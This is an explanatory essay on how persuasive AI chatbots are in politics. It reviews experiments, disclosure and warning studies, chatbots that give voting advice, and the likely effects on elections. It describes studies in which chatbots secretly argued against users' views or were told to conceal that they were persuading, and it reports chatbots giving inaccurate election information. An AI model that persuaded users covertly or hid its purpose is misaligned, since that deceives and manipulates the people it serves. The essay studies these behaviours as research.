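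Requiring an AI to be truthful can make it much less persuasive when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could both raise and lower belief, but they were far worse at raising it when instructed to be accurate. The same rule might do little to restrain a political campaign, since there are plenty of true arguments for and against most policies.

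### Donations and petitions

Saying you agree in a survey is easy, so researchers have also tested whether AI can get people to act. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers were presumably more used to talking than typing, and giving away a £1 bonus is easier than giving away savings. But the experiment does show that AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers to donations.

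In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could persuade people to sign real petitions. They used eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Talking to an AI model that argued for the petition raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

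The fact-heavy prompt was among the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies got the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the researchers found almost no correlation between how much each changed attitudes and how many signatures it won. With so few combinations, however, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, by a rough calculation.

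AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who had already supported it. In an election, the first effect would resemble converting the other side's voters, and the second would resemble getting one's own supporters to turn out. A campaign gains from either, but an experiment that measures only opinions would not detect the extra turnout.

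### Candidates and advertisements

Policies are easier to argue about than famous politicians, whom most voters have already judged. In experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in 2025, Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot that favoured one of them. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to a summary by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

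The team found larger effects in other experiments. Smithsonian Magazine reports an average shift of 10 points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections, and of 10 to 14 points in a smaller US experiment on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason is that Americans had already heard roughly nine years of argument over Trump, while few had heard much about psychedelics.

Commentators often compare these results with the effects of advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The apparently much larger AI effects are not directly comparable with this figure, because they were measured in points on a preference scale rather than points of vote share, and the participants and settings also differed.

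Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by showing some participants a video of up to a minute in which a human advocate argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the researchers estimated an effect of 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier survey, after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. AI was therefore about 1.5 times as persuasive as the video on tuition and 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisement on the minimum wage.

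A short video moved support for a policy by 13.5 points in a survey, yet advertisements move votes by less than one point. So a 20-point effect for AI in the same survey doesn't mean that AI would move anything like 20% of votes.

AI's advantage over advertising is recent. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used an older Claude model in a similar, earlier survey and found no clear difference between AI and human campaign material. By August 2025, all four models in the newer comparison were more persuasive than the advertisements.

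Some models are also more persuasive than others, so rival campaigns' systems may not cancel out. In the later of the two experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and xAI's Grok 4 moved it by 10.7, or 64% as much. In the earlier example with two very strong systems, Birch needed one at least 86% as effective as Alder's to keep the lead. A campaign that chose a less persuasive model could fall well short of that, at least until it found a better prompt or switched models.

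### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again. The same questions were answered by 2,782 people from the three policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Within this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

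Much of the fading seems to happen early. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If the newer models' effects faded similarly, an initial shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about 5 points in a month. A conversation in the last week of a campaign would therefore have a much larger effect on election day than one in the spring.

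The lasting effect is small, but it helps answer a common doubt about these experiments, that participants may tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Participants who were only being polite would be unlikely to still show the effect ten months later. A campaign or chatbot could talk to the same person many times, but researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would build a larger lasting effect or only replace what had faded.

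### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People who join these experiments know they are about to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the persuasion is part of ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
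- Another used a normal chatbot.
- The last group used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their view.

The hidden arguments moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer measure, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large rather than 21 times, at 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034. Standard deviations express a change relative to how widely people's attitudes vary.

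Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. That is a good reason to expect smaller effects in real life, but an average effect of 1 point has more than one possible explanation. If only one user in 20 mentioned the policy and the chatbot moved those people by the full 21 points, the average across all users would be about 1 point. It would be the same if everyone discussed the policy and the hidden arguments hardly worked. A company that steered conversations towards the policy would gain a great deal in the first case and very little in the second.

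Both explanations may be partly right. A chatbot that has to fit its case into answers on other topics has less room for the dozens of claims that AI makes in an open debate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that open advocacy matters. It found that AI models had no measurable effect on people's views when the models discussed politics without instructions to persuade, but a clear effect when instructed to argue for one side. Timing may also have contributed, since the open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks and its effect had less time to wear off.

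The result is most reassuring about the risk that an AI company might quietly bias its assistant on a single issue. It is less reassuring about a campaign like Alder's, because its systems can message voters and openly start arguments with those who are willing.

### Beyond the paid text conversation

People's willingness to talk politics with an AI is hard to judge from experiments that pay them to take part. In the 2025 project, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic fee, and on average they carried on for seven. This suggests that some people enjoy arguing with AI once they have started. But the participants had already set aside time for a survey, unlike a voter who gets a political text message while busy with something else.

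Human persuaders might compete better with AI in speech than in text. The AI's typical message was 294 words, which takes about two minutes to read aloud, so an AI that talks to voters by phone would lose much of the speed that put it ahead of the debaters. Being there in person might also help a human persuade, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

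They also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. AI might not out-persuade a friend who texts about an election, because the friend has years of trust to draw on. But some people now talk to the same AI system every day, and a system they had relied on for months might persuade them more easily than one they first used in a survey. The eight-week experiment is a first step towards testing this, but it covered only one policy and kept the persuasion hidden.

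Champion debaters and canvassers are not the best human persuaders in every respect. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026), the writer Linch distinguishes professional ability from the human peak, and gives Bill Clinton's in-person political conversations as an example of that peak. By the definition used here, AI has shown superhuman persuasion in text conversations between strangers who are paying attention, as far as anyone has been able to test, but nobody has compared it with a politician as gifted as Clinton in a crowded room.

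Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This absence is informative, but it could mean that few voters have agreed to long conversations with campaign chatbots, rather than that the conversations fail to persuade those who do.

None of these experiments checked anyone's vote. In the United States, turnout records are public, so researchers can look up whether a participant voted, but the secret ballot prevents them from seeing whom the person chose. To measure an AI campaign's effect on vote choice without relying on people's own reports, researchers could run the campaign in randomly chosen polling districts and compare the official counts there with those in districts without it.

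## Whether voters can recognise and resist AI persuasion

A persuasive AI system is less dangerous if people can tell when to discount what it tells them. Suppose Alder's system sends a voter named Rosa the selective campaign's message that Birch voted three times against money for her local hospital, without mentioning that each bill would have closed the emergency ward. To see through the message, Rosa has to:

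- notice that someone is trying to persuade her
- work out whose interest the message serves
- check whether its claims are true
- find the counterarguments it leaves out

Rosa could do all but the last and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the hospital votes are on the public record.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

Speed makes each of these harder. A rapid series of facts can feel more like a lesson than a sales pitch, so Rosa may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade her. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI systems to a human pace, participants rated how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Rosa also needs longer to work out whose interest the claims serve when one comes from a government report, another from a think tank and a third from a union leaflet.

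Rosa's ability to check claims suffers the most. The AI makes about 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes, or roughly one every 23 seconds. If Rosa needed two minutes to look up each one, checking them all would take 74 minutes. She would also have little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages leave people less opportunity to argue back than shorter, slower human ones. Like Christiano's low-information voter, Rosa also can't search for a fact if she doesn't know it is missing.

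She doesn't have to check everything, because one clear falsehood would give her a reason to distrust the rest. Suppose 11 of the 37 claims are false, which is about the 30% that researchers estimated for the most persuasive set-up in the 2025 experiments. If she picks three claims at random and checks them properly, her chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (26/37 × 25/36 × 24/35) ≈ 67%

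A voter who spent six minutes checking would therefore catch a careless liar two times out of three, but would not catch the message about the hospital votes, because it contains no false claim.

People would need some sense of which persuaders to check, and they seem to have almost none. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for only about 0.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as closely with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

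These ratings record people's impressions straight after a chat, and people might do better if they looked things up. But voters mostly rely on impressions too. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on who builds and runs the systems than on the audience. Some of the AI models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

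### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people resist persuasion. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. It had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and varied only what participants saw on the survey page.

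| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost three in ten of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

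Showing people the chatbot's instructions did make it less persuasive. People who read them found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more, though they were no angrier. They also stayed in the conversation at least as long as the others, so leaving early does not explain why they shifted less.

No group had a conversation without persuasion, so part of each shift may have come from answering the same question twice. If that added 2 points in every group, the chatbot's own effect would be 10.6 points without a label and 4.3 with the full disclosure, and the disclosure would have cut persuasion by about 59% rather than half.

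It is less clear which part of the disclosure worked. Participants in every group knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot. The third group also learned which position it would defend, how it would argue and that it was instructed to hide its purpose, and any of these could have put people on guard. If the instruction to hide its purpose caused most of the penalty, a campaign could avoid much of it by leaving that instruction out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that a campaign might describe its purpose misleadingly, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

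### A general warning

A warning that doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty would be easier to arrange. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short paragraph to read before they talked to an AI that would try to change their minds. It warned that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

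In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that also counted which of two charities they chose for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, a result just short of statistical significance. A version that also told people which side the AI would take reduced it by 3.5 points, so the extra detail added little or nothing.

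Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. That figure averages the percentage reductions across topics. Measured in points, warnings reduced persuasion by an average of about 2, compared with a shift of about 8 among people who saw no warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, and warnings may have removed well under half of the effect on topics where the AI was most persuasive.

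Giving people a general warning and showing them the chatbot's instructions both worked, while a label saying "AI-generated" did not. People seem to need to be reminded that a chatbot may have a purpose of its own, rather than told that it is a chatbot. Such a reminder helps them notice persuasion and ask whose interest it serves.

A warning does not necessarily help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Neither experiment compared how a warning affects an honest case and a misleading one. If Rosa discounts everything Alder's system tells her by half, she will also discount a true and relevant claim, such as that Birch plans to close rural hospitals. The warned participants' trust in AI in general fell by less than one point, which could be chance, so they had not simply come to distrust the technology as a whole. But Orchinik and Rand accept that researchers still need to find ways to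 make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

A warning that halved persuasion could still change who wins. If it reduced the number of voters who switched to Alder from 15,000 to 7,500, Birch would win by 502,500 votes to 497,500. But Alder would win again if the system were twice as persuasive.

### Letting an AI do the checking

Rosa could also use her own AI system, which could read as fast as Alder's system writes. It could look up all 37 claims in a few minutes, then tell her what Birch would probably reply.

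AI systems are fairly good at spotting false claims that have circulated publicly. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots leading questions about past election controversies, and none endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time. If Rosa's adviser caught three quarters of 11 false claims, about three would get past it. It would probably catch a smaller share of the lies that Alder's system invented for her alone, since no journalist would have investigated them.

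A lack of counterarguments may be a bigger problem, because a chatbot that tends to agree with users may not offer any. The makers of *CivicChats*, a tool that helps people think through ballot measures, built it partly because they believe mainstream chatbots tend to match users' beliefs rather than challenge them. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, similarly warned that a voter might come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

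AI advisers that researchers designed for voters have done well in experiments. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Participants given an AI guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than participants who used whatever source they preferred. Macdonald (2026) reports on three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues offered a voting-advice chatbot to nearly 2,900 people under 35 with no party affiliation and found large gains in knowledge. These results are a good argument for building such tools, but most people who ask an AI about an election use a general chatbot that was not designed to advise voters.

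### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Many Americans asked chatbots for help deciding how to vote before the midterm elections of November 2026. The New Republic describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded the ballot to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and asked which candidates matched his values. Claude helped him narrow the race to two Democrats, and he finished the ballot in half an hour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised a Los Angeles voter to choose the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman in an open primary from which two candidates would advance.

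Such voters were still a minority. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of US adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. In Britain, nearly 5% of voters had already used one to decide how to vote before the local elections in May, according to Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (2026). In Alder's election, 5% of the million voters is 50,000 people, which is more than Birch's lead of 20,000 without AI.

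Chatbots often refuse to recommend candidates, but not consistently. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test in which NPR reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots refused at first. When the reporters pressed them, often by claiming to be in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, who had the least help from party labels. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic pointed out that Claude had framed its lists as answers to the voters' own criteria.

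Studies of the accuracy of AI answers about elections got very different results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, and Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) examined questions about how to vote. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a broader test by the company Forum AI.

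| | What the researchers tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| States United | ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, mainly in three states, January and February | No factual errors, down from 7–8% the previous autumn, but ChatGPT left out candidates in 89% of answers about races for governor |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six chatbots, ten states with changing or disputed rules, June | 12% of English answers inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% incomplete or unclear |
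| Gardner | Seven AI services, October | 13.9% of answers on voting procedures inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% that could mislead a voter about how or when to vote |
| Bloomberg | Four chatbots, questions about elections | Nearly 36% of answers with at least one factual error |

The error rate depended heavily on the questions, the definition of an error and the chatbot. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for the election. All six chatbots did worse in Spanish. Gardner found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the version the researchers used, but the researchers said they had compared it with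 the public version and found similar answers.

If a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline, they are more likely to miss the chance to vote than to vote differently, and they can check the date on the state's election website. Mistakes about candidates are harder to catch and could sway many voters in the same direction. Voters who rely on the same chatbot would then resemble the 500 followers of a single persuader, whose shared errors ruined the accuracy of a 10,001-person electorate.

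### When deferring leaves a judgment one's own

Even a perfectly accurate adviser raises the question of whose judgment the vote expresses. Relying on people who know more can be reasonable. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert does. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could personally vouch for all of it. By the same reasoning, Rosa can take a chatbot's word for how Birch voted if she has good reason to trust it, much as she would a newspaper's.

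The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked where a layperson could get such reasons in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments that rival experts make against each other, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias and past performance. Most of these are hard to apply to a chatbot that recommends a candidate.

Agreement between chatbots means little if they rely on the same sources. Goldman made this point about followers who repeat whatever their guru believes, however many there are. Bias is difficult to assess because, as Batista told NPR, AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. A chatbot's past performance is the best guide to whether it gets deadlines right. It is a poor guide to whether the candidates it favours are good, because, as Schumpeter observed, voters can't test a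 political decision the way smokers test a cigarette.

People may instead extend the trust a chatbot has earned elsewhere. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whom NPR interviewed, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which he also uses for planning meals and looking for work. Good meal plans are little evidence that its judgment of senators is sound. Quick, smooth answers aren't a good reason to trust an adviser either. Goldman warned that polish can make skilled debaters seem better informed than they are, and AI systems are very polished. Forum AI's researchers found that the chatbots often gave biased or inaccurate answers with misleading confidence, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

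Deferring to others about values is harder to defend than deferring to them about facts. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that someone who accepts a moral conclusion purely on another person's word may be right without understanding why, and would then struggle to work out the answer in a slightly different case. A vote usually involves both the factual question of whether, say, Birch would close the emergency ward and the value question of how much that matters compared with lower taxes.

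Johnson kept the second kind for himself. He told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican but rejects candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration, then asked how the candidates compared. If he later learned that ChatGPT had misdescribed a senator's record, he would know which part of his reasoning to revise. His vote would be his own judgment in the sense used here, even though ChatGPT supplied most of the facts.

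The New Republic also mentions a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. If someone in her position follows the answer without asking for reasons, her only reason for the choice is that Claude recommended it. She can weigh and revise that reason only if she can find out whether Claude judges candidates well. If she would have voted just as readily for a different candidate that Claude recommended with an equally fluent explanation, her vote expresses Claude's judgment much more than her own.

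That may still be better than her alternatives. Many voters leave minor offices blank, guess or follow a party label. A recommendation based on their stated values could bring the result closer to what they want. A union member who copies the union's list of endorsements defers just as completely, but she knows what the union wants and can help vote out its leaders if they advise her badly.

### The trusted adviser as persuader

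The main objection to AI advisers is that whoever controls one is better placed to persuade its users than any campaign. Rosa is wary when Alder's system texts her, but she would not be wary of an adviser she had asked for help. She would also rely on it to check claims and give the other side's case, so if it were biased, all of these defences would fail at once. In the Covid-19 experiment, people who started with the correct answer gave it up about half the time after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong one.

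The eight-week experiment with a secretly biased chatbot is the best evidence against this worry, because the hidden arguments moved support for a policy by only 1 point. But those users had not asked for a recommendation, so the experiment did not test what happens when a voter asks a chatbot which candidate to choose. A biased chatbot would not have to wait for a chance to bring up the subject, because that voter has already raised it and wants an answer.

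Outsiders can influence an AI adviser, as can the company that runs it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, of how voters use chatbots to research candidates. The study estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week, and some Democrats think it gives their campaigns early answers about how to adapt. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR also found campaigns and influence operations writing material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Campaign websites supplied 4.6% of the citations that Gardner counted, while local and regional news outlets supplied 17%. A campaign might therefore do better to get its claims into a local news site, or to set up a site that looks like one. Rosa would then hear Alder's message from her own adviser, without the warning signs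 that come with a campaign text.

Someone outside the conversation may struggle to catch a biased adviser, because chatbots give different people different answers. A reporter who tested Rosa's chatbot might never see the advice that Rosa saw. The political scientist Adam Berinsky and colleagues are studying this variation. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Berinsky warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

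Voters can protect themselves to some extent by consulting systems from two companies and telling each to attack the other's recommendation. This recreates the debates in which people judged factual claims more accurately than with one adviser. It should expose a slant that only one company has, but not a false story that both systems picked up from the same website. It also takes time, and Siebelink turned to Claude because he had 61 candidates to get through.

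## How many votes persuasion can move

To erase Birch's lead of 20,000, Alder needed just over 10,000 voters in a million to switch. In experiments, AI systems have shifted opinions by 13 points in a quarter of an hour, but the participants had agreed to a conversation, and most of them talked about policies rather than candidates. A campaign has to get voters to respond, change their choice of candidate and make the change last until election day. Many political scientists who study campaigns doubt that anyone can do this on a large scale.

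### The sceptics' case

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They start with the party loyalty that many people acquire early in life and use to filter what they hear later. A lifelong Democrat who reads a good argument for a Republican has decades of reasons to weigh against it. Achen and Bartels trace this loyalty to group identity.

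The *persuadable electorate* is the set of voters whose choice could still change during a campaign, including the choice to vote at all. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) argues that few Americans are open to switching parties and that their number has been shrinking. Nearly all self-described independents prefer one party. Voters' opinions also match their party's more closely than they used to, so there are fewer voters like the Republican who supports abortion rights and might vote Democratic if a campaign told her where the candidates stand. For most voters, learning more about the candidates only confirms the choice they would have made from the party label.

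That still seemed to be true in November 2026. Democrats gained ground nearly everywhere in the US midterm elections, but *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing* (Grossmann 2026) reports that few people changed their minds and that most of the gains came from differences in who voted.

The voters who could be persuaded are also hard to reach. People who care little about politics tend to have the weakest attachments, but they are the least likely to read a political message, and they have many other things to look at. Most people who do pay attention have already decided.

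Simon and Altay add that advertising in general does less than its buyers hope. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements during the 2024 US presidential election. Yet when researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no effect on what those people knew, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted. For ordinary products, a 1% rise in advertising typically raises sales by about 0.1%. Changing a belief may not change a vote, since fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs about politicians but barely affect how people intend to vote.

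Simon and Altay published their paper in July 2025, before the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters. They claimed that people usually update their views only slightly, which now looks too strong, at least for people who sit through a conversation with a good AI system. The experiments don't affect their points about reaching voters or about the gap between opinions and votes.

### Forty-nine field experiments

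The best evidence on votes comes from experiments inside real campaigns. Typically, a campaign lists the voters it wants to persuade, and researchers choose at random which of them it contacts. Surveys or official precinct counts then show whether the contacted voters voted differently from the rest.

Kalla and Broockman combined 40 such studies of American elections, a few of which used natural experiments instead of random assignment. The campaigns used leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits, television and online advertisements. The table gives the average effect on the vote for the candidate or side that made contact.

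| Contest and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

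An effect of 0.13 percentage points means about one extra vote for every 800 people contacted. Kalla and Broockman treat this as zero, and the most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one extra vote for every 175 people.

Few of the older studies had measured face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it. Six of the nine took place in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. The nine studies together provided more than ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all the earlier work, and their average effect was also zero.

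Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain these results, though people often say it does. Birch's campaign would not know which voters researchers had told Alder's campaign to leave alone, so it would treat them the same as the voters Alder's canvassers visited. Any effect of Alder's canvassers would still appear as a difference between the two groups. Voters hadn't already heard too much either, because the great majority of people in the canvassing studies received no other persuasive visit.

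Kalla and Broockman found effects in only two circumstances. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign worked unusually hard to find voters who would object to them. In one study, the campaign surveyed voters to find persuadable ones and then mailed them leaflets, which raised its vote by 3.9 points. However, most people don't answer such surveys, so the method reaches few voters. Working America instead ran large experiments early in the campaign to find which groups were persuadable, then concentrated on those groups. This worked in some states but not others.

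The other circumstance was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately. Those effects faded before anyone voted, and the same methods usually stopped working as election day approached. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by then voters have already learned what they care to remember from the news, and they rely on party labels for the rest.

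Kalla and Broockman think campaigns can still matter. A candidate can gain votes by changing position or getting better press coverage, and they leave open the possibility that someone will invent more persuasive messages. AI may provide those messages. In the text experiments, AI moved opinion nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did. If the same ratio applied to votes in a general election, AI would win about one vote for every 400 people it talked to, or one in 100 at the top of Kalla and Broockman's range. This estimate is rough because the canvassers in those experiments had to work by text. AI might also make persuadable voters cheaper to find, since a chatbot can ask thousands of people what worries them, though people who ignore surveys may well ignore chatbots too.

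### Getting voters to reply

American campaigns tried conversational AI on a large scale in 2026, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published days before the midterms, describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

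The clearest figures on reach come from Wisconsin, which elected a state supreme court justice in April. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied, which is less than 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so the texts are very unlikely to have decided the race. The 1.1 million recipients equal about a third of Wisconsin's turnout in a presidential election, which shows how loosely campaigns use the word "undecided".

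Another company, Vector Political, reported higher rates. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), one of the company's partners said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, 0.5% to 2% of recipients have conversations even roughly like the long ones in the experiments. The company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts.

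These figures come from the sellers themselves and include replies from people who asked a question, complained or said they had already voted. Some recipients resent the texts. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who gets up to five political messages a day, told NPR that she would have no idea who was behind an AI system, even one that claimed to give her good information.

### From replies to votes

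To estimate what a persuasion campaign could do to a result, multiply four quantities:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × votes changed per person reached × share of those changes that last until election day × share that the other side does not offset

"Votes changed" means the net number of people who switch to the campaign's candidate. The gap between the candidates changes by twice as much as that candidate's vote share.

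Nobody has measured all four quantities for an AI campaign, so the table shows a low case and a high case. Every input is an assumption, though some are based on evidence.

| | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 1% | 10% | The reply rate in Wisconsin, and the top of Vector Political's range |
| Votes changed per 100 people reached | 1 | 10 | Kalla and Broockman's upper limit, scaled up for AI, and a guess far above it |
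| Share lasting until election day | 40% | 80% | Fading over about a month in the AI experiments, and a guess for the final week |
| Share not offset | 50% | 100% | A rival half as effective, and no rival at all |
| **Change in vote share** | 0.002 points | 0.8 points | |
| **Change in the gap** | 0.004 points | 1.6 points | |

The high case assumes that a campaign contacts every voter, that everyone who replies has a full conversation, and that one in ten of those people changes their vote. The last assumption is generous, because messages that change many opinions in surveys change far fewer votes.

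A shift as large as in the high case would have reversed any result in the table with an official margin of victory below 1.6 points, if the losing side alone had used the technology.

| Election | Margin in votes | Margin in percentage points | Reversed in the high case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Michigan, president, 2016 | 10,704 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 11,779 | 0.2 | Yes |
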